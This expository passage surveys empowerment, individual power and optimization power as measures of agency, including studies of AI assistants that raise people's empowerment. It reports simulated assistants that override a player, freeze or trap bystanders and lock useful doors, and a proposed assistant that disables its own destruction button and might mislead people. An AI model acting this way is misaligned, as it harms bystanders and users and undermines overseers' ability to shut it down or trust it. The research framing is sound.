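Capacity does limit what an agent can do in a single attempt. Suppose someone picks one of N mutually exclusive goals at random, all equally likely, and tells the agent which one it is. The agent chooses its actions accordingly. The goal G affects the final state S only through the actions A, and the final state determines which goal Ĝ the agent has reached, if any. This gives the chain G → A → S → Ĝ, so by the data-processing inequality

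I(G;Ĝ) ≤ I(A;S) ≤ C.

Fano's inequality then turns the shortage of information into a limit on success:

average success ≤ (C + 1) / log₂N.

Scarlett and Cevher use the same two steps to derive limits on statistical estimation. If the agent can react to what it sees along the way, C has to be the closed-loop capacity.

The bound is very loose on the grid. An agent on open floor can reach 13 cells in two steps and has an empowerment of 3.70 bits. The table compares the agent's actual success with the bound when the goals are N cells of the grid, including the 13 within reach.

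| Number of goal cells | Actual success | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 100% | none |
| 100 | 13% | 71% |
| 1,024 | 1.3% | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0013% | 24% |

The bound rules out nothing until there are more than 26 goals. A better proof would not lower the bound much, because the bound has to hold for every agent with 3.70 bits of empowerment, and some of them do far better than the walker. For example, an agent in a building with 100 rooms might have 100 actions, each of which leads to its own room 69% of the time and otherwise to one of the other 99 rooms at random. This agent also has 3.70 bits of empowerment, and it reaches 69% of its goals, almost exactly the most the bound allows.

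Other agents with 3.70 bits of empowerment do much worse. Suppose a teleporter has 2³⁷ destinations (about 137 billion) but works only one time in ten and otherwise leaves its user in place. Its capacity is a tenth of 37 bits, so its user also has 3.70 bits.

| Agent with 3.70 bits | Success at 13 goals that suit it | Success at 100 goals | Goals it can choose among with 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
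| Walker on open floor | 100% | 13% | 13 |
| Agent in the 100 rooms | 69% | 69% | 1 |
| Teleporter user | 10% | 10% | 1 |

A teleporter that works one time in a hundred but has 2³⁷⁰ destinations has the same capacity, and its user succeeds 1% of the time. Capacity alone therefore can't guarantee any particular success rate in a single attempt. It gives an upper bound on success in this task (a converse), but a lower bound (an achievability result) would require further assumptions.

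The last column of the table comes from a different quantity, which does govern single attempts. Renner, Wolf and Wullschleger, in *The Single-Serving Channel Capacity*, asked how many bits one use of a channel can carry if every message must get through with an error of at most ε. Translated to agents, this is the logarithm of the number of mutually exclusive goals among which an agent can choose freely, reaching whichever it picks with probability at least 1 − ε. They proved that the answer is approximately

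max (H_min(A) − H_max(A|S)), over all distributions p(a).

The formula has the same form as Shannon's but uses different entropies. H_min is the min-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the most likely value. H_max is the logarithm of the number of values that remain possible, in the worst case over S. Both are "smooth", meaning that one may first discard events with a small total probability. *One-Shot Capacity of Discrete Channels* (2010) explains why the tolerance for error matters. If every action has some chance, however small, of ending in the same failure, an agent that must never fail has zero bits, but one that may fail occasionally can have many.

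The measure from Renner et al. still lets whoever designs the code choose the goals, so it counts the goals that suit the agent best. The walker scores 3.70 bits because it can reach 13 cells, even if its owner wants it in a cell outside those 13.

### Preparing for an unknown reward

A later task often comes as a reward function, which assigns a score to every state, and the agent may have time to adapt to it. To prepare for such tasks, researchers in reinforcement learning (training agents through rewards) have tried having an agent learn "skills" before it receives any reward. A skill is a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state. One family of methods maximizes the mutual information between skill and state, so that an observer could easily identify the skill from the states the agent visits. This maximum is again a channel capacity, but its inputs are whole policies instead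 of fixed action sequences.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, analysed these methods by describing each policy by its state distribution, which is the probability of finding the agent in each state if the policy is stopped at a random time. A policy's expected reward is the average reward over this distribution. The distributions an agent can produce form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, and for any reward function one of the corners is optimal.

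Their main theorem concerns a game:

1. The agent chooses a starting distribution ρ.
2. An adversary, who knows ρ, chooses the reward function.
3. The agent moves to a new distribution ρ*. It pays the reward it still misses compared with the best policy, plus D(ρ*‖ρ) for the move.

The agent minimizes its worst-case loss by starting from the average state distribution of the skills. This minimum equals the maximum mutual information between skill and state.

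For example, suppose an agent can divide its time between two rooms in any proportion. The best skills are staying in one room and staying in the other, and their average is an even split. If the agent starts from that split, the adversary can impose a penalty of at most 1 bit, by making one room so valuable that the agent has to spend all its time there. If the agent starts with 90% of its time in the first room, the adversary can impose a penalty of 3.32 bits by making the second room that valuable.

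This result is exact, since starting from the average of the skills guarantees a maximum penalty and no other starting point guarantees a lower one. But unlike Shannon's theorem and Kelly's, it concerns a task that itself contains a KL divergence. The agent's penalty for moving is measured in bits, so it is less surprising that the answer comes out in bits. Eysenbach and his co-authors showed that this penalty corresponds to learning in one perfect step, taken directly in the space of state distributions, a model of adaptation they called "somewhat unrealistic and idealized". Real agents have to collect data, estimate the effects of their actions and adjust the parameters of a policy.

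They also proved that although each skill is optimal for some reward function, the skills don't include an optimal one for every reward function. Barring geometric coincidences, there are at most as many distinct skills as states, because all the skills in use must be equally far from their average, in KL divergence, and each additional skill further constrains where that average can lie. The number of corners can be as large as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so a world with 10 states and 4 actions can have up to 1,048,576 corners but at most 10 distinct skills. An agent that only picks the best of its learned skills will therefore fall short of the optimum for many rewards, and letting it learn more skills won't help, because the extra ones will be duplicates.

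### Empowerment as a radius

These results compare ways of preparing for a task from a given start. An empowerment-seeking agent also has to compare states, because it uses their empowerment to decide where to go. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, October 2026) extends the analysis to this comparison. It redefines empowerment using skills that can react to what happens instead of fixed action sequences, and the state at a random stopping time instead of the state after n steps. After each step the process continues with probability γ, so a γ close to 1 gives a long horizon.

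Their first theorem identifies the empowerment of a state with a radius. Consider all the state distributions that an agent can produce from there, and look for a central distribution q that minimizes the KL divergence from q to the farthest of them:

E(s) = min over q of max over reachable p of D(p‖q).

For the previous section's agent with three actions (left room, right room, random room), the centre is an even split between the rooms. Going left and going right each produce a distribution 1 bit away from the centre, while the random action produces the centre. The radius is 1 bit, which is also the agent's empowerment.

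Researchers had long suspected that highly empowered states are central in some sense. The theorem specifies the sense, which is different from being physically close to other states. In one experiment, Ji and her co-authors placed an agent in a small grid where it could enter some cells only if it carried a key. The agent that sought empowerment fetched the key first and then went to the middle of the room. In another experiment, they divided an 8 by 8 grid with a wall that had an opening in the corner. Empowerment was highest in the middle of each half when γ was 0.5 and at the opening when γ was 0.95, so the same agent would wait in different places depending on how far ahead it looked.

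They also derived an identity relating empowerment to the number of attempts an agent needs to reach a particular target. Suppose the agent restarts from the same state after each failed attempt. It can draw a new skill at random each time or keep repeating one skill. If eight equally likely skills each lead with certainty to a different room, reaching a given room takes eight attempts on average with random drawing and one with the right skill. The ratio is 8, and its base-2 logarithm is 3 bits. In general, empowerment is the average logarithm of this ratio for the best set of skills. Anyone can count attempts without knowing information theory. However, the average is taken over the targets that the skills tend to produce, so a target that the agent rarely reaches hardly affects it.

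### Gains from choosing a skill

The theorem that bears most directly on Salge's hypothesis concerns an agent that has learned its skills and then sees a reward function. It picks the skill with the highest expected reward and makes no further adjustment. Someone draws the reward of each state independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, so no state is favoured in advance. An agent that committed to a skill before seeing the rewards would average zero. Ji and her co-authors proved that the average reward J of an agent that chooses afterwards satisfies

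J ≥ 0.34 × I,

where I is the mutual information between skill and state, in bits. For the skills that attain the maximum, I is the empowerment of the state.

The proof compares one skill with picking a skill at random. An agent that learns the rewards and then chooses the better of these two options gains in proportion to the distance between their state distributions. If the mutual information is large, some skill's state distribution must be far from the average, so the gain can't be small.

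The inequality holds in one direction only, so a state with less empowerment can offer more reward. The paper's example compares two worlds. In the first, each of two skills always leads to its own target. In the second, each of three skills leads to its own target with probability 23/30 (about 77%) and to each of the other two with probability 7/60. The table gives the gains for these two worlds and for a more reliable version of the second.

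| World | Empowerment (bits) | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain | Actual gain if every reward has variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets, 100% reliable | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Three targets, 77% reliable | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Three targets, 85% reliable | 0.83 | 0.28 | 1.14 | 0.66 |

An agent maximizing empowerment should prefer the two reliable targets, but the three less reliable ones give a higher average reward, because the best of three random rewards tends to be higher than the best of two.

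The last column matters because the theorem sets the variance of each reward equal to the number of states, which makes rewards more spread out in the paper's three-target world than in its two-target world. With equal variances, the two-target world is slightly ahead and the reversal in the paper's example disappears. The reversal returns when the three skills are 85% reliable, so the conclusion is right even though the original numbers depend on the scaling.

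Ji and her co-authors chose this scaling so that splitting a state into two, each with its own random reward, leaves the distribution of an agent's total reward unchanged. But the guarantee of a fixed minimum gain per bit depends on the scaling, which makes rewards more extreme as the number of states grows. If every reward has variance 1 instead, the guaranteed gain shrinks by a factor of the square root of the number of states. No fixed guarantee per bit is possible in that case, because as a teleporter's destinations multiply and it becomes less reliable, its user keeps 3.70 bits while the average gain falls towards zero.

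Even with the paper's scaling, the guarantee can be far below the actual gain. An agent that can go to any of 1,000 rooms gains about 100 on average, while the theorem guarantees only 3.4. Ji and her co-authors found that the bound loosens as the number of skills grows and tightens as the agent's control becomes more reliable, so it is most informative when an agent reliably controls a few distinct outcomes.

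In continuous worlds the guarantee fails altogether for smooth rewards, which change only gradually from place to place. Suppose a robot can move its hand to any of a million distinct spots, all within a centimetre of one point. With γ = 0.9 it has 17.9 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, its best and worst skills differ by at most 0.018 units. With infinitely many spots the empowerment is infinite, but the skills still differ by at most 0.018 units. Adding sensor noise of a fixed size, as Jung and his colleagues did to keep empowerment finite, rules out this example because the robot can no longer tell neighbouring spots apart. But whoever sets the noise then decides which differences in position count, and the right setting depends on the later rewards.

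The guarantee can also fail in a finite world if the rewards aren't independent and equally variable. An agent that can choose any of 1,000 rooms has 9 bits of empowerment when γ = 0.9, but it gains nothing from the choice if all the rooms always give the same reward. Less extreme patterns weaken the guarantee in proportion to how little the rewards vary in their least variable direction. Ji and her co-authors called their theorem a partial answer to Salge's hypothesis. That description is fair, because the theorem guarantees some benefit from empowerment only under a specific model of an agent's complete ignorance of its future rewards.

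### Control without knowledge

An agent often also needs to find something out before it can reach a goal, and empowerment doesn't measure whether it has. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) proved that an agent can have either knowledge or control without the other. A spectator who sees everything but can't change anything has perfect knowledge and zero empowerment. Someone who can set a dial to any position but never sees the hidden state of the world has as many bits of empowerment as the dial allows and no knowledge. An agent can also predict an outcome perfectly without learning anything about the world, by forcing the outcome to be the same every time.

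Csaky's test case shows that maximizing empowerment can make an agent worse at reaching a later goal. A world contains a hidden 4-bit code, which the agent will need for a later task, and an irrelevant dial with 256 positions. The agent can either inspect the code or set the dial. Setting the dial offers 8 bits of empowerment, so an agent that maximizes empowerment sets the dial and later has to guess the code. It succeeds one time in 16, while an agent that inspects the code always succeeds. Making the code longer can bring the guessing agent's chance of success arbitrarily close to zero.

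Csaky also worked out when it is safe to maximize one score as a substitute for another. The method is to put both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract one from the other for every available option. The loss from maximizing the substitute is at most the largest difference minus the smallest. For that limit to be small, the scores must differ by nearly the same amount for every option, and it isn't enough for them to agree on the option the agent chooses. The scores for the code and the dial don't differ by nearly the same amount for every option.

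His remedy is to give an agent credit for controlling something only if doing so helps it discover the relevant facts or changes its later rewards. This solves the problem of the dial, but someone must first specify which facts are relevant, so the measure loses the independence from tasks that made empowerment attractive.

For an agent that gets one attempt in a noisy world, then, the two halves of an operational theorem, a converse and a guarantee, hold only for separate tasks. Fano's inequality gives a converse for hitting goals from a list, but the teleporter rules out a matching guarantee. The theorem on random rewards gives a guarantee for choosing among skills, but the three-target worlds show that more empowerment need not mean more reward. The two halves can't be combined because hitting a goal and collecting scaled random rewards are different objectives. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving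 AI* (2026) objects that channel capacity does not account for goal attainment, and instead bases its measure of human power directly on the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals.

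## Maximizing a person's empowerment: bounds and failures

An agent can also act to raise someone else's empowerment. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, took an interest in this because people's goals are hard to work out. In the usual approach, an assistant infers a person's goal from their behaviour and then helps them reach it. If it infers the wrong goal, its help may be worse than none. An assistant that instead widens the range of outcomes a person can bring about might be useful without knowing which one they want.

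*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) is an early proposal of this kind. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, but a robot has no reliable way to interpret a word like "harm". The paper replaces each law with a channel capacity. It uses the capacity from the robot's actions to its own sensors for self-preservation, from the person's actions to the person's sensors for protection, and from the person's actions to the robot's sensors for obedience. This last capacity is high when the robot stays within the person's influence and reacts to them consistently.

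In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser barrier blocks a person's way but doesn't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands beside the person and gets in the way. The robot has a reason to block the laser only when the person could reach the barrier within the time horizon of the calculation. Because this horizon is short, the robot would also resist restrictions that pay off later, such as environmental laws that limit what people may do now. Salge and Polani presented these simulations as proofs of principle and didn't claim that the three capacities add up to a complete ethics for robots.

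### Assistants in games and simulations

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches directly. It simulated a person on a grid, hemmed in by blocks too heavy for them to move, and an assistant that could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. One version of the assistant maximized the person's empowerment, and others inferred the goal from a list of candidates. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

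| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal with every cell as a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Inferring the person's goal works better than maximizing their empowerment when the assistant's list of possible goals is short and correct. Inference fails when the assistant puts a block on top of the true goal. The person then waits beside the block, which gives the assistant no new evidence, and neither of them moves again. An assistant that maximizes empowerment doesn't use a list of goals, so it can't be misled by a wrong one, but it takes longer because it also opens up routes the person doesn't need.

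Du and her co-authors then tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing site. Capacity was too slow to calculate during play, so as a proxy they simulated ten random sequences of actions from each state and measured the variance of the lander's final positions. The copilot, which shared the controls, received this variance as a small bonus on top of a reward for landing in the right place. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it.

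This is good evidence that the bonus helps, but weaker evidence about empowerment, because variance measures how far apart the outcomes are rather than how many of them the person can reliably tell apart and select, which is what capacity measures. Random gusts of wind, for example, would raise the variance but lower the capacity. The copilot also learned from the landing reward, so the study didn't test assistance without information about the task. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a stable lander in mid-air can reach more places than one on the ground.

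*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses effective empowerment, which counts only the influence of a person's actual behaviour. The method trains two predictors of a later state, one given the person's current action and one without it. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first prediction to the second for the state that occurs. This reward is high, on average, when the person's action affected the later state. The assistant learns to maximize the sum of these rewards over time, so it can prepare situations in which the person will have influence later.

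They tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human play took the person's role. The scores are average rewards.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Variance proxy | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

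Effective empowerment was the only method that clearly beat an assistant that acted at random. In one kitchen, the assistant learned to wait for the person to put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a second pot was closer to full.

Myers and colleagues also proved a bound on the person's average reward J:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J.

Here E is effective empowerment summed over time, β measures how rationally the person pursues reward, and e is about 2.718. The bound holds for long enough horizons if every state is reachable and the rewards don't favour some states over others. Quadrupling E doubles the guaranteed reward. For a given E, the guarantee shrinks as the person becomes more rational, so it is probably very loose for competent people. The paper also gives an example of people not wanting more options. A family that decides to have a child will have fewer choices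 of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't hinder them for that reason.

### Language models

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) later applied effective empowerment to agents built on language models, where states and actions are text. It measured the agent's own empowerment, to evaluate its abilities without writing a benchmark for each task. Counting how often each state follows each action doesn't work well with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" are counted as different states. The paper's estimator, EELMA, converts texts to lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. It then scores predictions of the future made with and without knowing the action, and subtracts the second score from the first.

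The estimates were checked in text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where effective empowerment can also be calculated directly. The agents ran on two 2024 models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and produced 800 trajectories. The rank correlation between estimated and directly calculated values was between 0.80 and 0.94, so the estimator ranks states well in small worlds. Its values in bits are less reliable, because each is the difference between two scores trained with lower bounds, and such a difference can be too high or too low.

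Song and his co-authors also found that empowerment correlates strongly with average task performance, both in these games and in web browsing and tool use. This is compatible with the earlier example, in which a skilled walker has zero effective empowerment because he always goes north. The agents in the two games were given randomly chosen goals. A capable agent with varying goals acts in varying ways, and the outcome reflects its actions.

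*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to the user, in response to coding assistants whose suggestions begin well but go on to implement the wrong functions. Its method, Empower, trains an assistant to maximize the programmer's effective empowerment without human feedback. The paper presents this as a proof of concept that a language model can learn to help people complete more tasks without a model of their intentions.

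### From attainment to capacity

All these projects assume that a person with more influence is better able to get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested this assumption mathematically in November 2026. They considered a person with N possible goals and an assistant that doesn't know which one the person has, and compared three quantities.

Individual power comes from Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. For each goal g, let C(g) be the probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it (discounted, if delay matters). Then

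individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all N goals,

where ζ is a number of at least 1 that determines how much reliability counts. With ζ = 1, someone who is certain to attain whichever of four goals they choose has 2 bits of individual power. Someone with a 90% chance at each has log₂(3.6), or 1.85 bits.

Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal G and the whole trajectory S of later states. It measures how much an observer learns about the person's goal from watching the trajectory. If there are N equally likely goals, it can't exceed log₂N bits. Capacity is closed-loop empowerment calculated over the whole trajectory.

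The three quantities form a chain, with directed information (the influence that the person's actual behaviour exerts forward in time) as an extra link:

B ≤ I(G;S) ≤ I(A→S) ≤ capacity.

B is a floor that depends only on individual power and N. The proof goes through the chain from left to right:

1. Suppose that no trajectory satisfies two goals. An observer sees which goal the trajectory satisfies and guesses that the person was pursuing it. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, so its error rate e is at most one minus the average of C(g).
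2. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty about the goal can remain after such a guess. With ζ = 1, goal revelation is therefore at least B = log₂N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), where e is now that largest possible error rate and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If the person succeeds no more often than random guessing would, B is zero.
3. The goal can affect the trajectory only through the person's actions, so the trajectory can't reveal more about the goal than the directed information from actions to states.
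4. Directed information can't exceed capacity, which is its maximum over all ways of behaving.

Step 3 needs directed information because actions can respond to states, as in the umbrella example. If the first state is random and the person's action only indicates whether it matched the goal, someone who knows the action can learn more about the goal by seeing that state. This violates the condition for the ordinary data-processing inequality.

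For four goals with a 90% success rate, B is 2 − 0.469 − 0.158, or 1.37 bits. An environment that lets someone succeed that often must give them at least that much capacity. The chain also limits success, so a person with 1 bit of capacity can't average more than 81% over four goals. A person who can only choose between two of the four outcomes achieves 50%. The chain is a converse, like the bound on single attempts in the previous section. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors showed with two counterexamples that it offers no guarantee in the other direction.

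### The switchboard

A person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and wants to enter one particular room. There is also a board with seven switches that nobody cares about. The assistant can make the doors work and freeze the switches, or make the switches work and lock the doors. The person has three steps.

If the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven or wait at each of the three steps. That makes 8 choices per step and 8³ = 512 distinct trajectories, or 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter one of the four rooms at one of the three steps, or never enter one. That makes 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits.

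| Assistant's choice | Capacity (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Chance of attaining the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Doors work | 3.70 | 2 | 100% |

An assistant that maximizes capacity locks the doors. Adding switches or steps can make the difference arbitrarily large. The assistant would still lock the doors if it counted only final states, as in the 2005 definition of empowerment, because the switches then offer 64 states (6 bits) and the doors 5 (2.32 bits).

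The example doesn't contradict Myers and colleagues' theorem, because they assumed that rewards favour no state. Under that assumption, a person is as likely to care about a pattern of switches as about a room. They also used effective empowerment, which changes what the assistant would do here. A person who keeps trying the doors exerts no influence while the doors are locked and 2 bits when they work, so an assistant that maximizes effective empowerment would unlock them. It could still go wrong if the person found the doors locked and started to play with the switches.

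### Swapped controls

In the second counterexample, a person has one of two equally likely goals and a control for each. Each control produces its intended outcome 90% of the time and otherwise produces a failure that looks the same for both goals. An observer therefore learns the goal 90% of the time and learns nothing the rest of the time, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

Now suppose someone swaps the controls and the person goes on using them as before. Each outcome still identifies the goal perfectly, because an observer who knows about the swap can correct for it. Goal revelation, directed information and capacity therefore all remain 0.9 bits. But the person's success rate drops from 90% to zero, and the floor B, which depends on success, falls from 0.531 bits to zero. Effective empowerment can't detect the problem, and neither can any other formula that ignores which outcome belongs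 to which goal.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether people learn. Someone who discovers the swap can use the other control and succeed 90% of the time again. Salge and Polani noted in 2017 that their measure doesn't depend on which of a robot's reactions follows which of a person's actions, as long as the pairing is consistent, and they expected people to learn the robot's responses as a kind of command language. That expectation is reasonable when there are few controls and many attempts. With hundreds of controls, or a single attempt, a person may never be able to use the influence that the measure counts.

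### How often the scores agree

The counterexamples are extreme by design, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random states across 1,000 environments of 50 states each. In every state a person chose one of eight actions, which led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve it.

The chain held in every state, as it must. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor B 0.274 bits. Of the 2.32 bits of initial uncertainty about the goal, noise in the outcomes concealed 1.69 bits. Another 0.14 bits stayed hidden because two goals sometimes required the same action.

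Capacity and goal revelation picked the same state as the best of 50 in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and B did so in 41.8%. Random picks would agree 2% of the time, not the 50% implied by the paper's comparison with a coin flip. Where the scores disagreed, the choices were usually close. The state with the most goal revelation ranked on average at the 98th percentile for capacity. Capacity is therefore a decent guide in these random worlds, but they contain no useless switches or swapped controls, and the agreement weakened as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew.

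Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors also proposed a way to monitor deployed systems using records of what users tried to do and what happened. The method allows goals to overlap. Goal revelation is at least the KL divergence between the actual success rate and the rate that would result if goals and outcomes were paired at random. If users have 16 possible goals, succeed 90% of the time and satisfy two goals per attempt on average, the chance rate is 2/16 and the bound is 2.25 bits out of a possible 4. Users who always failed at their goal while achieving two others would still score 0.19 bits. An operator needs to know the success rate to calculate the bound, and for most purposes the success rate is more useful.

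### Bystanders

An assistant that empowers its user can disempower someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in random layouts of a 5 by 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained assistants either to maximize the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to infer and serve the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each figure covers 100 layouts.

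| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any decrease, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would score about 50%. The 27–56% range for empowerment shows that unintended losses to bystanders are common, but not that assistants that maximize empowerment are usually bad for bystanders. The 96% figure for goal inference is a much clearer sign of systematic harm.

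The researchers examined the worst layouts and found that the harm arose in several ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did nothing for the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that goal inference made this worse because it treats the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

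One possible remedy is for the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward.

### Power as the ability to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham wanted their individual power formula to avoid both problems, neglecting goals and neglecting other people. They define a goal as a set of states in which the person's wish is fulfilled, and list properties that a measure of the person's capability to attain it should have. The measure should depend only on the probabilities of what will happen, be zero exactly when the person cannot attain the goal, equal 1 once they have attained it, and follow from the capabilities at the next step. More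 than one formula satisfies these axioms, and the paper uses the simplest, the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for each step of delay.

Seven further axioms determine how to combine capabilities across goals. For instance, all goals count equally, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Moving some probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, so a choice between two certain outcomes is worth more than a choice between two coin tosses. When two independent situations are combined, their powers must add. Apart from the choice of unit, only log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ with ζ greater than 1 satisfies all seven axioms. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2.

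This measure gives the switchboard zero value for someone who cares only about the rooms, and it detects the swapped controls. But a score doesn't correspond to a definite success rate. With ζ = 2, a score of 2 bits can mean four goals the person is certain to achieve or sixteen goals that each have a 50% chance of success.

The result also depends heavily on the list of goals. The walker and the teleporter user from the previous section both have 3.70 bits of capacity. If the goals are the 13 cells the walker can reach, and the teleporter can reach them too, the walker has 3.70 bits of individual power and the teleporter user has 0.16 (ignoring delay). If the goals are all 137 billion of the teleporter's destinations, the teleporter user has 30.4 bits, even though the teleporter fails nine times in ten.

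Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power as −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power), where ξ is a positive number that sets how much inequality matters. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits of power each have a total of 2 bits. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the total is 0.91. No gain by the stronger person could raise it above 1, so an assistant with this objective has a strong reason to free a trapped bystander.

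The assistant needs a model of what people would do for each goal they might have, but it doesn't need to know anyone's actual goal. Capacity requires no such model, because it assumes the best possible use of every option. The difference is clearest when an assistant chooses how many options to offer. Suppose a person picks the wrong item from a menu more often as the menu grows. A longer menu always offers at least as much capacity, but individual power is greatest at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, where β again measures how rational the person is, so a higher ζ favors a shorter menu. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, individual power is greatest at 19 items. The person then gets the item they wanted only 53% of the time, compared with 83% for a menu of five.

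An assistant that models human error also has a reason to ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay causes a 1% loss, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the assistant should ask once before it acts. In another example, the assistant usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently end its help. They also expect that it might sometimes mislead people about one another's behaviour, if false beliefs helped those people coordinate.

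Errors in the model directly affect the objective. An assistant that overestimates how well people can use what it offers will overestimate their power, and training could favour such mistakes because they raise its score. Heitzig and Potham call this risk "wishful thinking". For this reason, their assistant chooses higher-scoring actions more often, rather than always taking the highest-scoring one.

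## Optimization power: how improbable is an outcome this good?

Empowerment measures the range of outcomes an agent could bring about, whether or not it wants any of them. Optimization power ranks outcomes from worst to best and measures how unlikely chance would be to produce one at least as good as the actual outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed it as a single scale for both minds and mindless processes such as natural selection. The phrase became common in writing about those risks, often without a definition. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) criticizes Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for relying on the notion but explaining it only in equally vague terms.

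Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, gave a definition that needs two ingredients, the optimizer's preference ordering and a measure of how much of the space of possibilities each outcome takes up. The score of an outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x).

The baseline distribution P gives the probabilities of outcomes without the optimizer. In Yudkowsky's simplest version, all outcomes are equally likely, so one just counts them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a default distribution, which may describe what would happen if the agent did nothing. Preferences affect the score only through the order of the outcomes, so the score is the same whether the best outcome is slightly or vastly better than the next. Versions based on utilities are meant to account for the size of that difference.

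Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and a process reaches the second-best. Two of the eight are at least that good, a share of 1/4, so the process scores 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores zero. A random pick scores 1.09 bits on average, so a score of 1 or 2 bits means little by itself.

The score depends on the baseline. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) gives the example of someone tossing three coins who wants as many heads as possible. The table adds a second baseline, in which each coin is bent and lands heads 90% of the time.

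| Result | Score with fair coins (bits) | Score with bent coins (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 3.00 | 0.46 |
| 2 heads | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 1 head | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 0 heads | 0 | 0 |

Getting three heads is an achievement with fair coins but normal with bent ones. Successive heads also add different numbers of bits. With ten fair coins, ten heads score 10 bits but nine heads score only 6.54, because there are ten ways to get exactly nine.

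### How many random draws

Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) quotes a definition by which a solution has about 20 bits if it would take a million random tries to match, and objects that the meaning of a random try is unclear. We can define a random try as an independent draw from the baseline. Each draw then has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of matching or beating a k-bit outcome, so the average number of draws needed is exactly 2ᵏ. This average is four for the second-best of eight outcomes and 1,048,576 for a 20-bit outcome. The actual number varies a lot. About a million draws will match or beat a 20-bit outcome only about 63% of the time, and a 99% chance requires 4.6 times as many.

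This relates the score to a task that can be stated without mentioning bits, and the answer is exact for a searcher who can only draw blindly. But it is a much smaller discovery than Shannon's theorem, because the number of draws follows in one line from the definition of the score, whereas the connection between capacity and error-free communication isn't apparent until it is proved.

The number of bits is a poor measure of the work involved in most real searches, which aren't blind draws. Finding one particular number among 1,048,576 scores 20 bits. If each wrong guess rules out only itself, as with a combination lock, the search takes about 524,000 guesses on average. If the searcher can ask whether the number is above any chosen value, 20 questions are enough.

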